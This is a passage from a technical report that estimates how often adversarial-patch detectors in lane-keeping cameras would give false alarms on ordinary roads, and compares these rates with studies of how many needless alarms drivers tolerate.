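At 100 km/h, a camera recording 20 frames a second captures 720 frames per kilometre, or one every 1.4 metres. A detector that flags 1% of attack-free frames would flag 7.2 of them per kilometre. At 50 km/h, the car takes twice as long to cover the distance, so the figures double to 1,440 frames and 14.4 flags. The detector would flag 720 frames an hour at any speed, because the camera always captures 72,000 frames an hour.

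The false positive rates for photographs in the previous section's table run from 0.17% to 28.2%. At 100 km/h, these rates would mean between 1 and 200 flagged frames per kilometre, if the camera's frames had the same mix of easy and hard images as the photograph collections.

A slow detector checks fewer frames than the camera records. The region-growing detector by Liang and colleagues needs about 1.5 seconds per image, so at 100 km/h it could check one frame every 42 metres, or 24 per kilometre. A 1% false positive rate would then mean 0.24 flagged frames per kilometre. Liang and colleagues suggest checking a sample of frames for this reason, but the detector would then check a 36-metre adversarial patch only once or twice.

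### Rates per lane line and per clip

The false positive rate of the lane verifier by Xu and colleagues is per lane line, not per frame. If the chance of wrongly rejecting one real line is p and the frame contains k lines, then

share of frames flagged = 1 − (1 − p)^k

provided that the errors are independent. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected 5% of real lines in their validation images, and on the test images it rejected about 4%. With two lines in view, 4% per line becomes 7.8% per frame, or 56 flagged frames per kilometre at 100 km/h. With four lines, it becomes 15.1%, or 108 flagged frames.

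The errors are probably not independent, because low sun or worn paint tends to affect all the lines in a frame. If the verifier always rejected either all four lines or none, the rate per frame would stay at 4%, or 29 flagged frames per kilometre. The formula's result is therefore near the top of the possible range.

Some tests count whole video clips rather than frames. A ten-second clip at 100 km/h covers 278 metres, so a kilometre contains 3.6 clips. A detector that flags 1% of clips would flag 0.036 clips per kilometre, 200 times fewer than the number of frames it would flag at a rate of 1% of frames. A flagged clip may contain more than one alarm.

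### Why flagged frames are not alarms

Suppose a harmless mark stays in view for 40 metres as the car approaches. At 100 km/h it appears in about 29 frames, each taken 1.4 metres closer than the last. If the detector flags one of these frames, it will probably flag many of the others, and together they would form a single alarm event lasting up to 1.4 seconds.

The same 1% of flagged frames can therefore mean very different numbers of alarms:

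- If every flag stands alone, there are 7.2 alarm events per kilometre.
- If the flags come in runs of 29, there are 0.25 per kilometre, or one every 4 kilometres.
- If they all come from a sealed joint that stays in view for a kilometre, there is one alarm event every 100 kilometres.

A test on separate photographs would give all three detectors the same false positive rate.

Marks also differ in how long they stay in view. The example camera from the earlier sections might pick out a narrow tar snake across the lane from 20 metres away until it leaves the bottom of the image at 6 metres, which is 14 metres of travel, or 10 frames. A repair patch 36 metres long that first appears 46 metres ahead stays in view for 76 metres, or 55 frames. Each mark can cause one alarm, but the repair patch counts more than five times as heavily in a false positive rate per frame.

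A tester could drive the same road at two speeds to find out whether random errors or marks cause most of the alarms. Halving the speed doubles the number of frames per kilometre, and so doubles the alarms from random errors. The number of alarms caused by marks should stay about the same, because the car passes the same marks.

Counting alarm events also requires a rule for gaps. A detector might flag a tar snake for 12 frames, miss it for two and flag it for another 15. Counting this as two alarms would make a flickering detector look worse than a steady one. A tester could join flags less than a second apart, but on a badly cracked road this would merge alarms from different marks.

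### Counting marks instead of frames

The calculation can also start from the marks themselves. If a road has n marks of one kind per kilometre, and each has a chance q of triggering an alarm, that kind contributes n × q alarms per kilometre. Adding up the six kinds gives

false alarms per kilometre = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + n₆q₆

This formula doesn't contain the car's speed or the frame rate, although both can affect q. The camera studies give neither the number of marks per kilometre nor the chance that one triggers an alarm, so every number in the table is an assumption. The low case represents a new highway under cloud, the middle case an ordinary road on a mostly dry, sunny day, and the high case an old, heavily repaired road in low sun after rain. The detector also gets worse from the low case to the high case. Each cell shows marks per kilometre × chance of an alarm = alarms per kilometre.

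| Mark | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar snakes | 1 × 0.1% = 0.001 | 10 × 1% = 0.10 | 50 × 5% = 2.5 |
| Skid marks | 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.0005 | 1 × 1% = 0.01 | 2 × 5% = 0.1 |
| Shadows | 1 × 0.1% = 0.001 | 5 × 1% = 0.05 | 20 × 5% = 1.0 |
| Puddles and wet glare | 0 | 1 × 1% = 0.01 | 10 × 5% = 0.5 |
| Worn or ghost markings | 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.0005 | 0.5 × 4% = 0.02 | 2 × 20% = 0.4 |
| Repair patches | 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.001 | 2 × 3% = 0.06 | 5 × 10% = 0.5 |
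| **Total** | **0.004** | **0.25** | **5.0** |

The low case means one false alarm every 250 kilometres, and the middle case means one every 4 kilometres. In the high case, a car travelling at 100 km/h would produce one about every 7 seconds. The high total is 1,250 times the low one because the number of marks rises 29-fold, the average chance of a false alarm per mark rises about 43-fold, and the two increases multiply.

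Tar snakes make up 40% of the middle total and half of the high one. Each is less likely than a repair patch to cause an alarm, but there are many more of them. If these proportions are roughly right, counting tar snakes and testing how often they trigger the detector would narrow the estimate more than doing the same for any other mark.

If each mark is in view for 40 metres and the detector flags every frame that shows it, the middle case gives false positives in 1% of all frames, as in the frame-based example. The low case requires a false positive in only about one frame in 6,000. In the high case, three or four marks would be in view at any moment, so some alarms would merge and the driver would experience fewer but longer ones.

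A test on photographs of tar snakes would still not be enough to find q. Suppose the detector flags 1% of such photographs. If it gives the same result on all 29 frames of a tar snake, then 1% of tar snakes cause an alarm. If its results on the frames were independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 29 would be 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. On a road with ten tar snakes per kilometre, the number that cause an alarm could be 0.1 in the first case or 2.5 in the second. Video of the car's whole approach to each tar snake would be enough to measure q.

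### What a persistence rule removes

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive flagged frames. If frames were independent and the rule required three flags in a row, the number of alarms per kilometre at 100 km/h would be

720 × p³ × (1 − p)

The last factor is needed because a new run has to follow an unflagged frame. With p at 1%, the result is 0.0007 alarms per kilometre, or one every 1,400 kilometres, compared with 7.1 per kilometre without the rule. The third flag comes 0.1 seconds after the first, so the rule would reduce false alarms by a factor of 10,000 while delaying each alarm by less than 3 metres of travel.

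The real gain is probably far smaller, because successive frames show the same road. In a simple model, the detector flags the frame after a flagged one with probability c. If it still flags 1% of frames overall, there are 7.2 × (1 − c) runs of flagged frames per kilometre, and a fraction c² of these runs last at least three frames.

| Chance that the next frame is flagged too | Average run | Alarms per km without the rule | Alarms per km with the rule | Share removed |
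|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 frame | 7.1 | 0.0007 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 2 frames | 3.6 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 0.72 | 0.58 | 19% |
| 96.5% | 29 frames | 0.25 | 0.23 | 7% |

In the last row, which is the closest to a detector that reacts to tar snakes, the rule leaves more than 300 times as many alarms as it would if frames were independent. Requiring ten flags in a row would remove only 27% of these runs. Requiring twenty would remove about half, but the alarm would come 0.95 seconds after the first flag, and the Dirty Road Patch took only about 0.9 seconds on average to push the simulated car out of its lane.

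Real detectors probably make both kinds of error. Suppose half of the flagged frames are isolated mistakes and half come from marks that the detector flags in all 29 frames. Without a rule, there would be about 3.6 alarms per kilometre from isolated mistakes and 0.125 from marks. The three-frame rule would remove nearly all the alarms from isolated mistakes but none of those from marks. The total would fall by 97%, and a developer who published only that figure would give the false impression that the rule works against harmless marks.

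### What a test without false alarms can prove

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many on the road. If each image has a probability p of producing a false positive, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n.

The limit of about 3% from Liang and colleagues' 100 benign images would mean 21 flagged frames per kilometre at 100 km/h and 20 frames a second. Lowering the limit to one flagged frame per kilometre would take about 2,200 independent images without a false positive. Ruling out a rate above the low case given earlier would take nearly 19,000 such images.

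Video frames are easy to collect in such numbers, but they are not independent. At 100 km/h, 10,000 consecutive frames cover 14 kilometres, or about 350 separate views of 40 metres each. If only these views count as independent, a test with no false positives puts an upper limit of about 0.9% on the false positive rate, rather than the 0.03% calculated from the raw number of frames.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by counting alarm events over a distance. If alarms occur at random at an average rate r, the chance of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−rD). Suppose the aim is to show that there is less than one false alarm per 800 kilometres. Setting r to 1/800 and the chance to 5% gives

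D = 800 × ln 20 ≈ 2,400 km

A single alarm during the test would raise the required distance to about 3,800 kilometres, and two would raise it to about 5,000. A good detector could easily fail the 2,400-kilometre test. One with a true rate of one alarm per 1,600 kilometres, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing it without an alarm.

The recordings that researchers use to test attacks are much too short for this purpose. The 40 ten-second clips in the main Dirty Road Patch test by Sato and colleagues would cover only 11 kilometres even at a constant 100 km/h. A detector with no false alarms on the original, attack-free clips could still have a true rate of 0.27 per kilometre, slightly worse than the middle case.

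*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that autonomous vehicles would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. False alarms are probably far more frequent than deaths, so a few thousand kilometres may be enough to measure their rate.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, points out that the classical argument behind such calculations assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, including the environment and the pattern of driving. Strictly, a new threshold or software update would require another 2,400 kilometres of driving. Developers can avoid repeating the drive by running each new version on recorded video. But if they adjust the detector until it raises no alarms on that video, they need fresh recordings to check the result.

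### A measured rate from lane departure warnings

Nobody appears to have published a false alarm rate per kilometre or per hour for a patch detector on ordinary roads. The closest measurement found is for a camera-based lane departure warning, which alerts drivers when they drift over a lane line. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle On-Road Test Report* (Harrington, Lam and colleagues, 2008) describes tests of a prototype in a 2007 Honda Accord around Detroit. The 335-kilometre route combined freeways, main roads and local roads, some with faded or missing lane lines. The team drove the whole route by day and about half of it again in the evening.

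The driver and observers in the car judged each alert, and the researchers later checked these judgements against video and driving data. An alert counted as a nuisance if the driver did not need to correct anything immediately. The lane departure function produced 3.2 nuisance alerts per 100 miles (0.020 per kilometre) in October 2007 and 6.9 per 100 miles (0.043 per kilometre) in February 2008.

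These rates correspond to only about 10 alerts in the first test and 21 in the second. If the true rate had been the same both times, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The engineers had also changed the system between the tests, and the February roads had salt residue and some leftover snow.

One cause in February was that the camera followed "black tar to fill cracks in the road surface" instead of the lane line, so a tar snake produced a driver alert in at least one well-documented road test. Other causes were glare from oncoming traffic, a fault in the car's data network, and warnings about a clear shoulder or lane while the car was still between its lane lines. In October, the causes were rain, which reduced the contrast of the lines, and places where one lane split into two. Harrington and colleagues do not count the tar alerts separately,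 so the rate of tar alerts in February could be anywhere from 0.002 per kilometre (one alert in the whole test) to just under the total of 0.043.

The table compares these rates with the three assumed cases. The hourly figures are based on an average speed of 56 km/h, calculated from the 213,309 miles and 6,164 hours that the U.S. Department of Transportation reports for a later field test of the same type of system.

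| Case | Basis | Per km | Distance between alarms | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Assumed | 0.004 | 250 km | 0.2 |
| Lane departure nuisance alerts, October 2007 | Measured | 0.020 | 50 km | 1.1 |
| Lane departure nuisance alerts, February 2008 | Measured | 0.043 | 23 km | 2.4 |
| Middle | Assumed | 0.25 | 4 km | 14 |
| High | Assumed | 5.0 | 0.2 km | 280 |

The measured rates lie between the low and middle cases. A patch detector whose alarms last 29 frames would have to flag no more than 0.08% to 0.17% of frames to match them. Most published rates for photographs are at least four times as high.

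A patch detector could well produce more alarms than the lane departure function did on the same road. The lane departure warning sounds only when the car seems to be crossing a line, so a tar snake can trigger it only if it looks like a lane line and lies close to the car's path. The function also needs to track the lines on both sides. In October, it did so for 85% of the distance at 55 mph and above, but for only 22% between 25 and 35 mph. Weighted by the distance driven at each speed, it was available for about 59% of the route, which raises the October rate to 0.034 per kilometre of operation. A patch detector that kept running on the worst roads would have more opportunities for false alarms.

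Other differences could make the measured rates too high for a comparison. A nuisance alert can be correct by the system's own rule, for example when the driver deliberately drifts towards an empty shoulder. The prototype also used lane-tracking technology from 2007, and the network fault caused part of the February figure. The measurement is useful mainly because it shows that a lane-tracking camera can alert the driver every 20 to 50 kilometres in ordinary driving.

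### Why an average misleads

An average false alarm rate per kilometre can be far from the rate on the roads where people do most of their driving. Suppose a region's drivers cover 80% of their distance on roads like the low case, 19% on roads like the middle case and 1% on roads like the high case. The average is 0.1 false alarms per kilometre, or one every 10 kilometres. On the low-case roads, drivers get one every 250 kilometres. Half of all the alarms occur on the 1% of the distance driven on high-case roads.

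Harrington and colleagues' results show some clustering of this kind. Across all warning functions, the nuisance rate at 55 mph and above was 6.8 per 100 miles in both tests. Between 45 and 55 mph, it was 7.0 in October but 19.1 in February, when this speed range accounted for 17 of the 35 nuisance alerts but only 29% of the distance. Salt residue, which reduced the contrast of the lane lines on many local and main roads, may be part of the reason, and so may the network fault.

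Lane-keeping failures cluster too. Wang and colleagues analysed driving data from production cars and found that faded lines were much more likely to cause a failure when combined with poor light, bad weather or complex road geometry. False alarms from a patch detector may cluster in a similar way, since an old road can have sealed cracks, worn paint and repair patches in the same place, and rain or low sun affects all of them at once. The formula with separate kinds of mark would then underestimate false alarms on the worst stretches if its values of q came from tests in good conditions.

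False alarm rates can differ enough between drivers for the drivers to notice. In *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation*, Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011) studied 108 people who drove cars with the crash warning system in Michigan. They counted a drift warning as false if video showed that the car had not crossed a lane boundary. Drivers with the highest rates of false drift warnings agreed more strongly that the system had warned them unnecessarily, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those with the lowest rates.

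Commuters are the extreme case because they pass the same marks every day. Commuters who drive 20 kilometres each way on 220 days a year cover 8,800 kilometres. At an average of one false alarm per 800 kilometres, they would average 11 false alarms a year each. But if a given mark either always triggers the detector or never does, the same average could mean that 5% of them pass a triggering mark once each working day and get 220 alarms a year, while the other 95% get none.

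The time of day can further narrow which drivers get false alarms. Someone who drives east in the morning and west in the evening may face low sun both ways, and a glossy tar snake on that route could cause an alarm every clear day for several weeks in spring and autumn, while a neighbour who drives the same road at noon might never get one.

Driving the same roads repeatedly also weakens a distance test. Sato and colleagues selected their clips from more than 33 hours of recordings made between San Jose and San Francisco. At an average of 75 km/h, that would be about 2,500 kilometres, just enough for the test described above. But the two cities are only about 75 kilometres apart, so the recordings probably repeat many of the same stretches. A tester who drove a 40-kilometre commute 60 times would cover 2,400 kilometres, and could still approve a detector that raises a false alarm on every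 drive along a neighbouring road.

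## How many false alarms drivers tolerate

In the most direct experiment on the question, drivers rejected four needless beeps an hour and lukewarmly accepted one an hour. At 100 km/h, one an hour is one every 100 kilometres. Of the three assumed cases in the previous section, only the new highway under cloud stays below that rate. The experiment dates from 1996 and involved 15 people, so it gives only the order of magnitude of the limit.

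### Nine weeks of random alarms

For *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance* (1996), Lerner, Dekker and colleagues fitted a speaker, a small lamp and a button in the participants' own cars. The eight women and seven men, aged 26 to 56, drove as usual for nine weeks, averaging about 13 hours a week. The equipment sensed nothing on the road and sounded alarms at random times. When an alarm sounded, drivers had to look at the lamp, on the passenger-side windscreen pillar, in place of the glance at the road that a genuine warning would require. Pressing the button in time earned $4 if the lamp was blinking, which meant the alarm was real, but pressing it cost $1 if the lamp was dark, which meant the alarm was false.

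Drivers heard three real alarms every week, while the rate of false alarms changed. Most alarms were a rapid beep, but for one week each driver heard a recorded male voice repeating "check light". The last column of the table is calculated from the three real alarms and the average driving time of 13 hours a week.

| False alarms | Sound | Duration | Distance between false alarms at 100 km/h | Share of all alarms that were real |
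|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four an hour | Tone | 1 week | 25 km | 5% |
| One an hour | Tone | 1 week, plus a practice week | 100 km | 19% |
| One an hour | Voice | 1 week | 100 km | 19% |
| One per four hours | Tone | 2 weeks | 400 km | 48% |
| One per eight hours | Tone | 3 weeks | 800 km | 65% |

Drivers rated their annoyance daily on a scale from 1 (not annoying at all) through 5 (tolerable) to 9 (extremely annoying). Average ratings ranged from 2.33 in the practice week to 3.85 at four tones an hour. One voice alarm an hour was about as annoying as four tones an hour, and both were significantly more annoying than all the other conditions. In the final interviews, eight of the 15 drivers complained about the voice, and some said their passengers had mimicked it.

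These averages look low partly because a third of the drivers hardly reacted to any of the alarms. In the more annoying conditions, 40% to 50% of the ratings were 5 or higher. Even in the least annoying condition, about 15% of the daily ratings were that high.

Once a week, the drivers also rated how acceptable a crash warning system would be if it gave false alarms at that week's rate, on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) through 5 ("can't tell") to 9 (highly acceptable). Only the four-an-hour tone and the voice averaged below 5. The other conditions averaged between 5.87 and 6.79, closer to "can't tell" than to "highly acceptable". The two lowest-rated conditions scored significantly lower than one tone per four hours and one per eight hours, but not significantly lower than one tone an hour, so the evidence for a limit of one an hour is weaker than it looks from the averages.

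Lerner and colleagues recommend that tones not sound much more than once an hour, and suspect that even this rate would be too high for many drivers. When false alarms came once every eight hours of driving, the drivers heard one or two a week and hardly seemed to mind.

The method probably underestimates annoyance because the alarms had nothing to do with danger, the drivers knew the equipment was temporary, and no rate lasted more than three weeks. A rate that drivers rejected in this experiment is probably too high for a real system, and even one they accepted might be. However, the alarms were random, and drivers might be less annoyed by an alarm when they can see what caused it.

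The real alarms may also have made the lowest false alarm rates more acceptable to drivers. At one false alarm per eight hours, most alarms were real, and each real one could earn the driver $4. A driver using a patch detector with the same false alarm rate would almost never get a reward for paying attention.

### Lane warnings in field tests

Working systems have produced nuisance alerts at rates close to those in this experiment. In Harrington and colleagues' two road tests, the lane departure warning gave about 1.1 and 2.4 nuisance alerts an hour.

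*Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report* (Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues, 2010) covers the Michigan field test, in which 108 drivers used a later version of that system. Each driver had a car for 12 days with the warnings off and 28 days with them on. With the warnings on, drivers left their lanes less often and used their turn signals more, and 72% said they would like the system in their own cars.

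That 72% is only indirect evidence about lane warnings. The system also warned of forward collisions, fast approaches to curves and vehicles in the next lane, and drivers found the blind-spot detection most useful. A driver could want the whole system while disliking its lane warnings. Nodine and colleagues, who evaluated the same test independently, concluded that the alerts were highly accurate, so the 72% is also weak evidence about a system whose alarms are mostly false.

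An earlier field test suggests that drivers can learn to prevent some needless alerts. *Road Departure Crash Warning System Field Operational Test* (LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that warned drivers who drifted out of their lane or approached a curve too fast. In total, 78 people drove about 130,000 kilometres, with the warnings off for the first week and on for the next three. The system stayed silent while the turn signal was on, so drivers could avoid an alert by signalling before a lane change. They used their signals 9% more per mile once the warnings were on. Drivers have no similar way to prevent an alarm at a tar snake, other than taking another road.

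Surveys also suggest that car owners tolerate some false alarms. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, cite two by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In the first, 43% of owners had received forward collision warnings when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 21% disliked the false or unnecessary warnings. In the later one, the figures were 61% and 12%. These percentages don't show how often the warnings sounded, because an owner who remembered one needless warning a year would count the same as one who heard several a week.

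### Drivers who switch the warnings off

Whether drivers switch a warning off is better evidence of their tolerance than their answers to a questionnaire. *Many Drivers Turn Off Lane Departure Warning* (2016), in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, describes an IIHS check of 184 Hondas that owners had brought to two Virginia dealerships for servicing. All the cars had both forward collision warning and lane departure warning. Owners had switched off forward collision warning in one car and lane departure warning in two-thirds of the cars.

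The IIHS researchers suspected that many unwanted alerts came from lane changes without a turn signal and shifted lanes at roadworks. A driver who gets enough of these alerts could switch off a system that works as designed.

Annoyance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two warnings, because the lane warning was much easier to switch off in Hondas. The figures are also ten years old. Many newer cars vibrate the steering wheel or steer gently back into the lane instead of beeping, and the share of owners who switch these systems off may be quite different.

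For *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) collected data from General Motors cars whose owners could switch the warnings off, and tracked the settings as the cars' mileage grew. The same method would suit a patch detector well, since it could show whether drivers keep a patch alarm on after months of passing harmless marks. The test would need to record which warnings share a switch, because a driver annoyed by patch alarms might turn off a useful lane departure warning along with them.

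### False alarms and understandable ones

A driver's reaction also depends on whether the alarm makes sense. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) separate two kinds of needless alarm. An unnecessary alarm has a cause the driver can recognise, such as a car edging out of a parking space, but the driver sees no need for a warning. A false alarm seems to come at random.

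They tested the difference on 64 people aged 20 to 35 in a driving simulator. Each person drove for about 27 minutes and encountered 17 events. Twelve resolved themselves, such as a car entering the lane at an intersection and then stopping. The other five required the driver to brake or steer. One group of 16 people had no warning system, and the other three had the systems in the table. The false alarms sounded 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so they seemed unrelated to anything on the road.

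| System | Alarms the driver needed | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Drivers braked at needless alarms | Average speed reduction at needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 of 5 | 3.3 | None sounded | None sounded |
| Unnecessary alarms | 5 of 17 | 3.8 | 82% of the time | 3.35 m/s |
| False alarms | 5 of 17 | 2.5 | 35% of the time | 0.23 m/s |

Drivers trusted the system with unnecessary alarms about as much as the accurate one, but they trusted the system with false alarms significantly less. A count of correct and incorrect alarms would miss this difference and rate the systems with unnecessary and false alarms as equally bad.

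The braking figures exaggerate the effect of the alarms, because a driver would often slow down for an intruding car anyway. Behaviour at four of the dangerous events is better evidence, since all three systems gave a correct warning there. Drivers accustomed to unnecessary alarms braked most often. Those accustomed to false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like the drivers without a warning system. At the fifth dangerous event, which developed very quickly, the groups did not differ significantly.

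Lees and Lee conclude that designers should work harder to eliminate false alarms than unnecessary ones, but drivers still may not tolerate large numbers of unnecessary alarms. Twelve needless alarms in 27 minutes, as in this study, is about 27 an hour, nearly seven times the rate that drivers rejected in the 1996 experiment. Lees and Lee expect that unnecessary alarms could annoy drivers who experienced them for longer.

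### What a driver would make of an alarm at a tar snake

Drivers could find an alarm at a tar snake understandable because the mark is in plain view. A driver who hears the same beep beside three of these lines of black sealant may connect the beep with the sealant. Nadler and colleagues cite an experiment by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin in which older people gave warnings lower false-alarm ratings when they could see a reason for them. A short message about an unusual road mark might have a similar effect.

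Drivers may, however, tolerate fewer false alarms from road marks because the reason for them is harder to understand. Anyone can see why software might react to a car that intrudes into the lane, but few drivers have heard of adversarial road patches, and most have driven over thousands of tar snakes without harm. They would also have little time to find the cause. If the detector first detects a narrow tar snake from 20 metres away, a car at 100 km/h reaches it in 0.7 seconds.

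The detector's inconsistency would make the cause even harder to recognise. On a road with five harmless marks per kilometre, a driver who gets one alarm every 100 kilometres passes 500 marks for each one that triggers the detector, and would find it almost impossible to learn which marks cause alarms. A detector that beeped at every glossy tar snake would be easier to understand, but it would beep far more often than drivers would tolerate. Reducing false alarms could therefore make the remaining ones seem more random.

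Lees and Lee's full classification sorts alarms by whether the designer intended them, whether the driver can tell what caused them, and whether they are useful. The designer of a patch detector does not intend an alarm at a tar snake, so such an alarm falls outside their "unnecessary" class, which covers intended alarms. It is "inadvertent" if the driver recognises the cause and "false" if not. Inadvertent alarms may help drivers understand the system but may also damage its credibility, though Lees and Lee did not test them.

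Most drivers would probably think the alarm was false, because the mark does not look dangerous and similar marks almost never set it off. A commuter who gets the alarm at the same place every morning would soon recognise the cause, but the alarm would still be useless.

The manufacturer could change how many alarms drivers tolerate by presenting the system as a monitor of the car's lane detection. An alarm would then be intended and useful whenever the car started to follow a tar snake (a line of crack sealant). But drivers would also notice when the car followed one without a warning.

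### The allowance per kilometre and per mark

The table lists the calculated and measured false alarm rates beside the rates that drivers rated. The forward collision figure comes from a US government field test that Lees and Lee cite. In that test, 66 drivers drove 49,000 miles with the system on and had 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles.

| Rate | Basis | Alarms per km | Distance between alarms | Alarms per hour at 100 km/h |
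|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch detector, high case | Assumed | 5.0 | 0.2 km | 500 |
| Patch detector, middle case | Assumed | 0.25 | 4 km | 25 |
| Lane departure nuisance alerts, February 2008 | Measured | 0.043 | 23 km | 4.3 |
| Four tones an hour | Drivers found it unacceptable | 0.04 | 25 km | 4 |
| Lane departure nuisance alerts, October 2007 | Measured | 0.020 | 50 km | 2 |
| One tone an hour | Borderline | 0.01 | 100 km | 1 |
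| Patch detector, low case | Assumed | 0.004 | 250 km | 0.4 |
| Forward collision false alarms | Measured | 0.0028 | 360 km | 0.28 |
| One tone per four hours | Drivers found it acceptable | 0.0025 | 400 km | 0.25 |
| One tone per eight hours | Drivers found it acceptable | 0.00125 | 800 km | 0.13 |

The middle case produces 25 alarms an hour and the high case 500, compared with a limit of one an hour. The exact limit is uncertain, but even if drivers tolerated four an hour, the middle case would be about six times too high. The low case meets the limit of one an hour, but its alarm rate is still about three times one per eight hours.

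If drivers' patience depends on time rather than distance, as these hourly figures imply, a driver in town at 50 km/h could accept twice as many alarms per kilometre as a driver at 100 km/h. One alarm an hour would then mean one every 50 kilometres in town. But town streets may have more repairs and sealed cracks per kilometre, and the extra false alarms from these would offset the higher tolerance.

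A developer can convert each tolerable false-alarm rate into a limit on how often a harmless mark may trigger the detector. With five marks per kilometre, a driver at 100 km/h passes 500 marks an hour. If one false alarm an hour is tolerable, each mark can have at most a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance of triggering the detector. The table repeats the calculation for roughly the numbers of marks in the middle and high cases.

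| Tolerated false alarms | 5 marks per km | 20 marks per km | 90 marks per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four an hour | 1 in 125 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,250 |
| One an hour | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| One per four hours | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| One per eight hours | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 72,000 |

For comparison, the middle case assumes that about 1 mark in 80 triggers the detector, and the high case about 1 in 18. Both figures are guesses. The calculation is more useful as a target, because it shows how many marks a test has to include. By the rule for tests without false alarms, a developer would have to test about 1,500 different marks and get no alarms to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 mark in 500 triggers the detector.

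The limits are also strict compared with the published false positive rates. At 20 frames a second, one 29-frame alarm an hour takes up 0.04% of all frames. The lowest rate in the earlier table of photograph tests was 0.17%, for video of a banana.

### Other warnings use up the same patience

In the 1996 experiment, the drivers rated alarms only from the test equipment. A modern car can also warn about lane departures, forward collisions, speeding, drowsiness and vehicles in the blind spot. If drivers will tolerate only a limited number of needless alarms in total, those from other systems reduce the number they will accept from a patch detector.

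Suppose a driver tolerates one needless alarm an hour in total, and the existing warnings produce 0.8. The patch detector can then add only 0.2 an hour, or one every 500 kilometres at 100 km/h. With five marks per kilometre, the chance of a mark triggering an alarm would have to fall from 0.2% to 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

In some cars, the existing warnings may already produce as many false alarms as drivers will tolerate, before a patch detector adds any. At 100 km/h, all the warning functions of Harrington and colleagues' prototype together would give about 4.2 nuisance alerts an hour, slightly more than the rate that drivers found unacceptable. A current car may give far fewer.

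Nobody has shown that annoyance adds up in this way. Drivers might judge each warning system separately and tolerate false alarms from the ones they find useful, as the popularity of blind-spot detection suggests. They would have little reason to tolerate a patch detector's false alarms, because most would never get a useful alarm from it.

### One real alarm in 10,500

Even a detector with a tolerable false alarm rate could give alarms that are almost never real. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument about collision warnings in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems* (1997). Dangerous situations have a low base rate, meaning they occur rarely in ordinary driving, so even an accurate warning system can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

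For a patch detector, let a be the number of attacks per kilometre, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the number of false alarms per kilometre. Then

share of alarms that are real = a × d / (a × d + f)

If there is one attack per million kilometres, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 100 kilometres will average 0.95 real alarms and 10,000 false ones over a million kilometres. About one alarm in 10,500 would then be real. The attack rate is an assumption and could be much too high or too low.

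| Change to the example | Real alarms |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 10,500 |
| The detector catches every attack | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One false alarm every 800 km | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 100 times as many attacks | About 1 in 106 |

Reducing false alarms improves a driver's experience much more than detecting more attacks, which makes almost no difference. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could give only one false alarm in slightly more than a million kilometres. At five marks per kilometre, fewer than one in five million harmless marks could trigger an alarm.

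Real threats are much more common for collision warnings than for patch detectors. In a hypothetical example for city buses, Nadler and colleagues assume ten real threats per 100 miles. Even at their most sensitive setting, with 20 false alarms over that distance, one alarm in three would be real.

The experiments on trust also used alarms that were real far more often than a patch alarm would be. In Lees and Lee's simulator, 29% of alarms were real, and in the worst week of the 1996 experiment, about 5% were. Nadler and colleagues cite a study by Bliss and Acton in which drivers who had 50% false alarms crashed less than those who had 25% or none. They suggest that the unreliable system made those drivers pay more attention. This benefit would probably disappear if only one alarm in thousands were real, because ignoring the alarm would nearly always be the right decision.

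A low share of real alarms might still be acceptable if drivers only glanced at the road after each false one, but some may brake or swerve. Nadler and colleagues cite a simulator study in which frequent false alarms led to more unnecessary braking. If one false alarm in 10,000 caused a crash (an invented figure), the detector in the example would cause about one crash for every attack it caught. Only alarms that reach the driver can cause these reactions.

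Under the same assumptions, a driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would get 150 false alarms a year and encounter one attack about every 67 years.

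## Ways to lower the false alarm rate and what they cost

In the middle case, false alarms would have to fall by 96%, from 25 an hour to one, the rate that drivers only just accepted. Raising the threshold could achieve this but would also let more attacks through, as Xu and colleagues found with their lane verifier. Other remedies give the detector more information or change how the car responds to an alarm.

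### Training on difficult harmless examples

A developer can run a patch detector on ordinary road footage, collect images of the marks that trigger it, and retrain it with those images labelled as free of attacks. This could help detectors that contain a trained network, such as the lane verifier or SpaNN. A plain entropy or gradient rule has only a threshold to tune.

Nobody appears to have tested this on a patch detector with labelled road marks. The closest evidence comes from lane detection, where Zhang and colleagues, who built the LanEvil++ benchmark, developed a training method called Attention Area Mixing++. It has three steps:

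1. The software selects hard examples, meaning images on which the lane detector's accuracy is below average.
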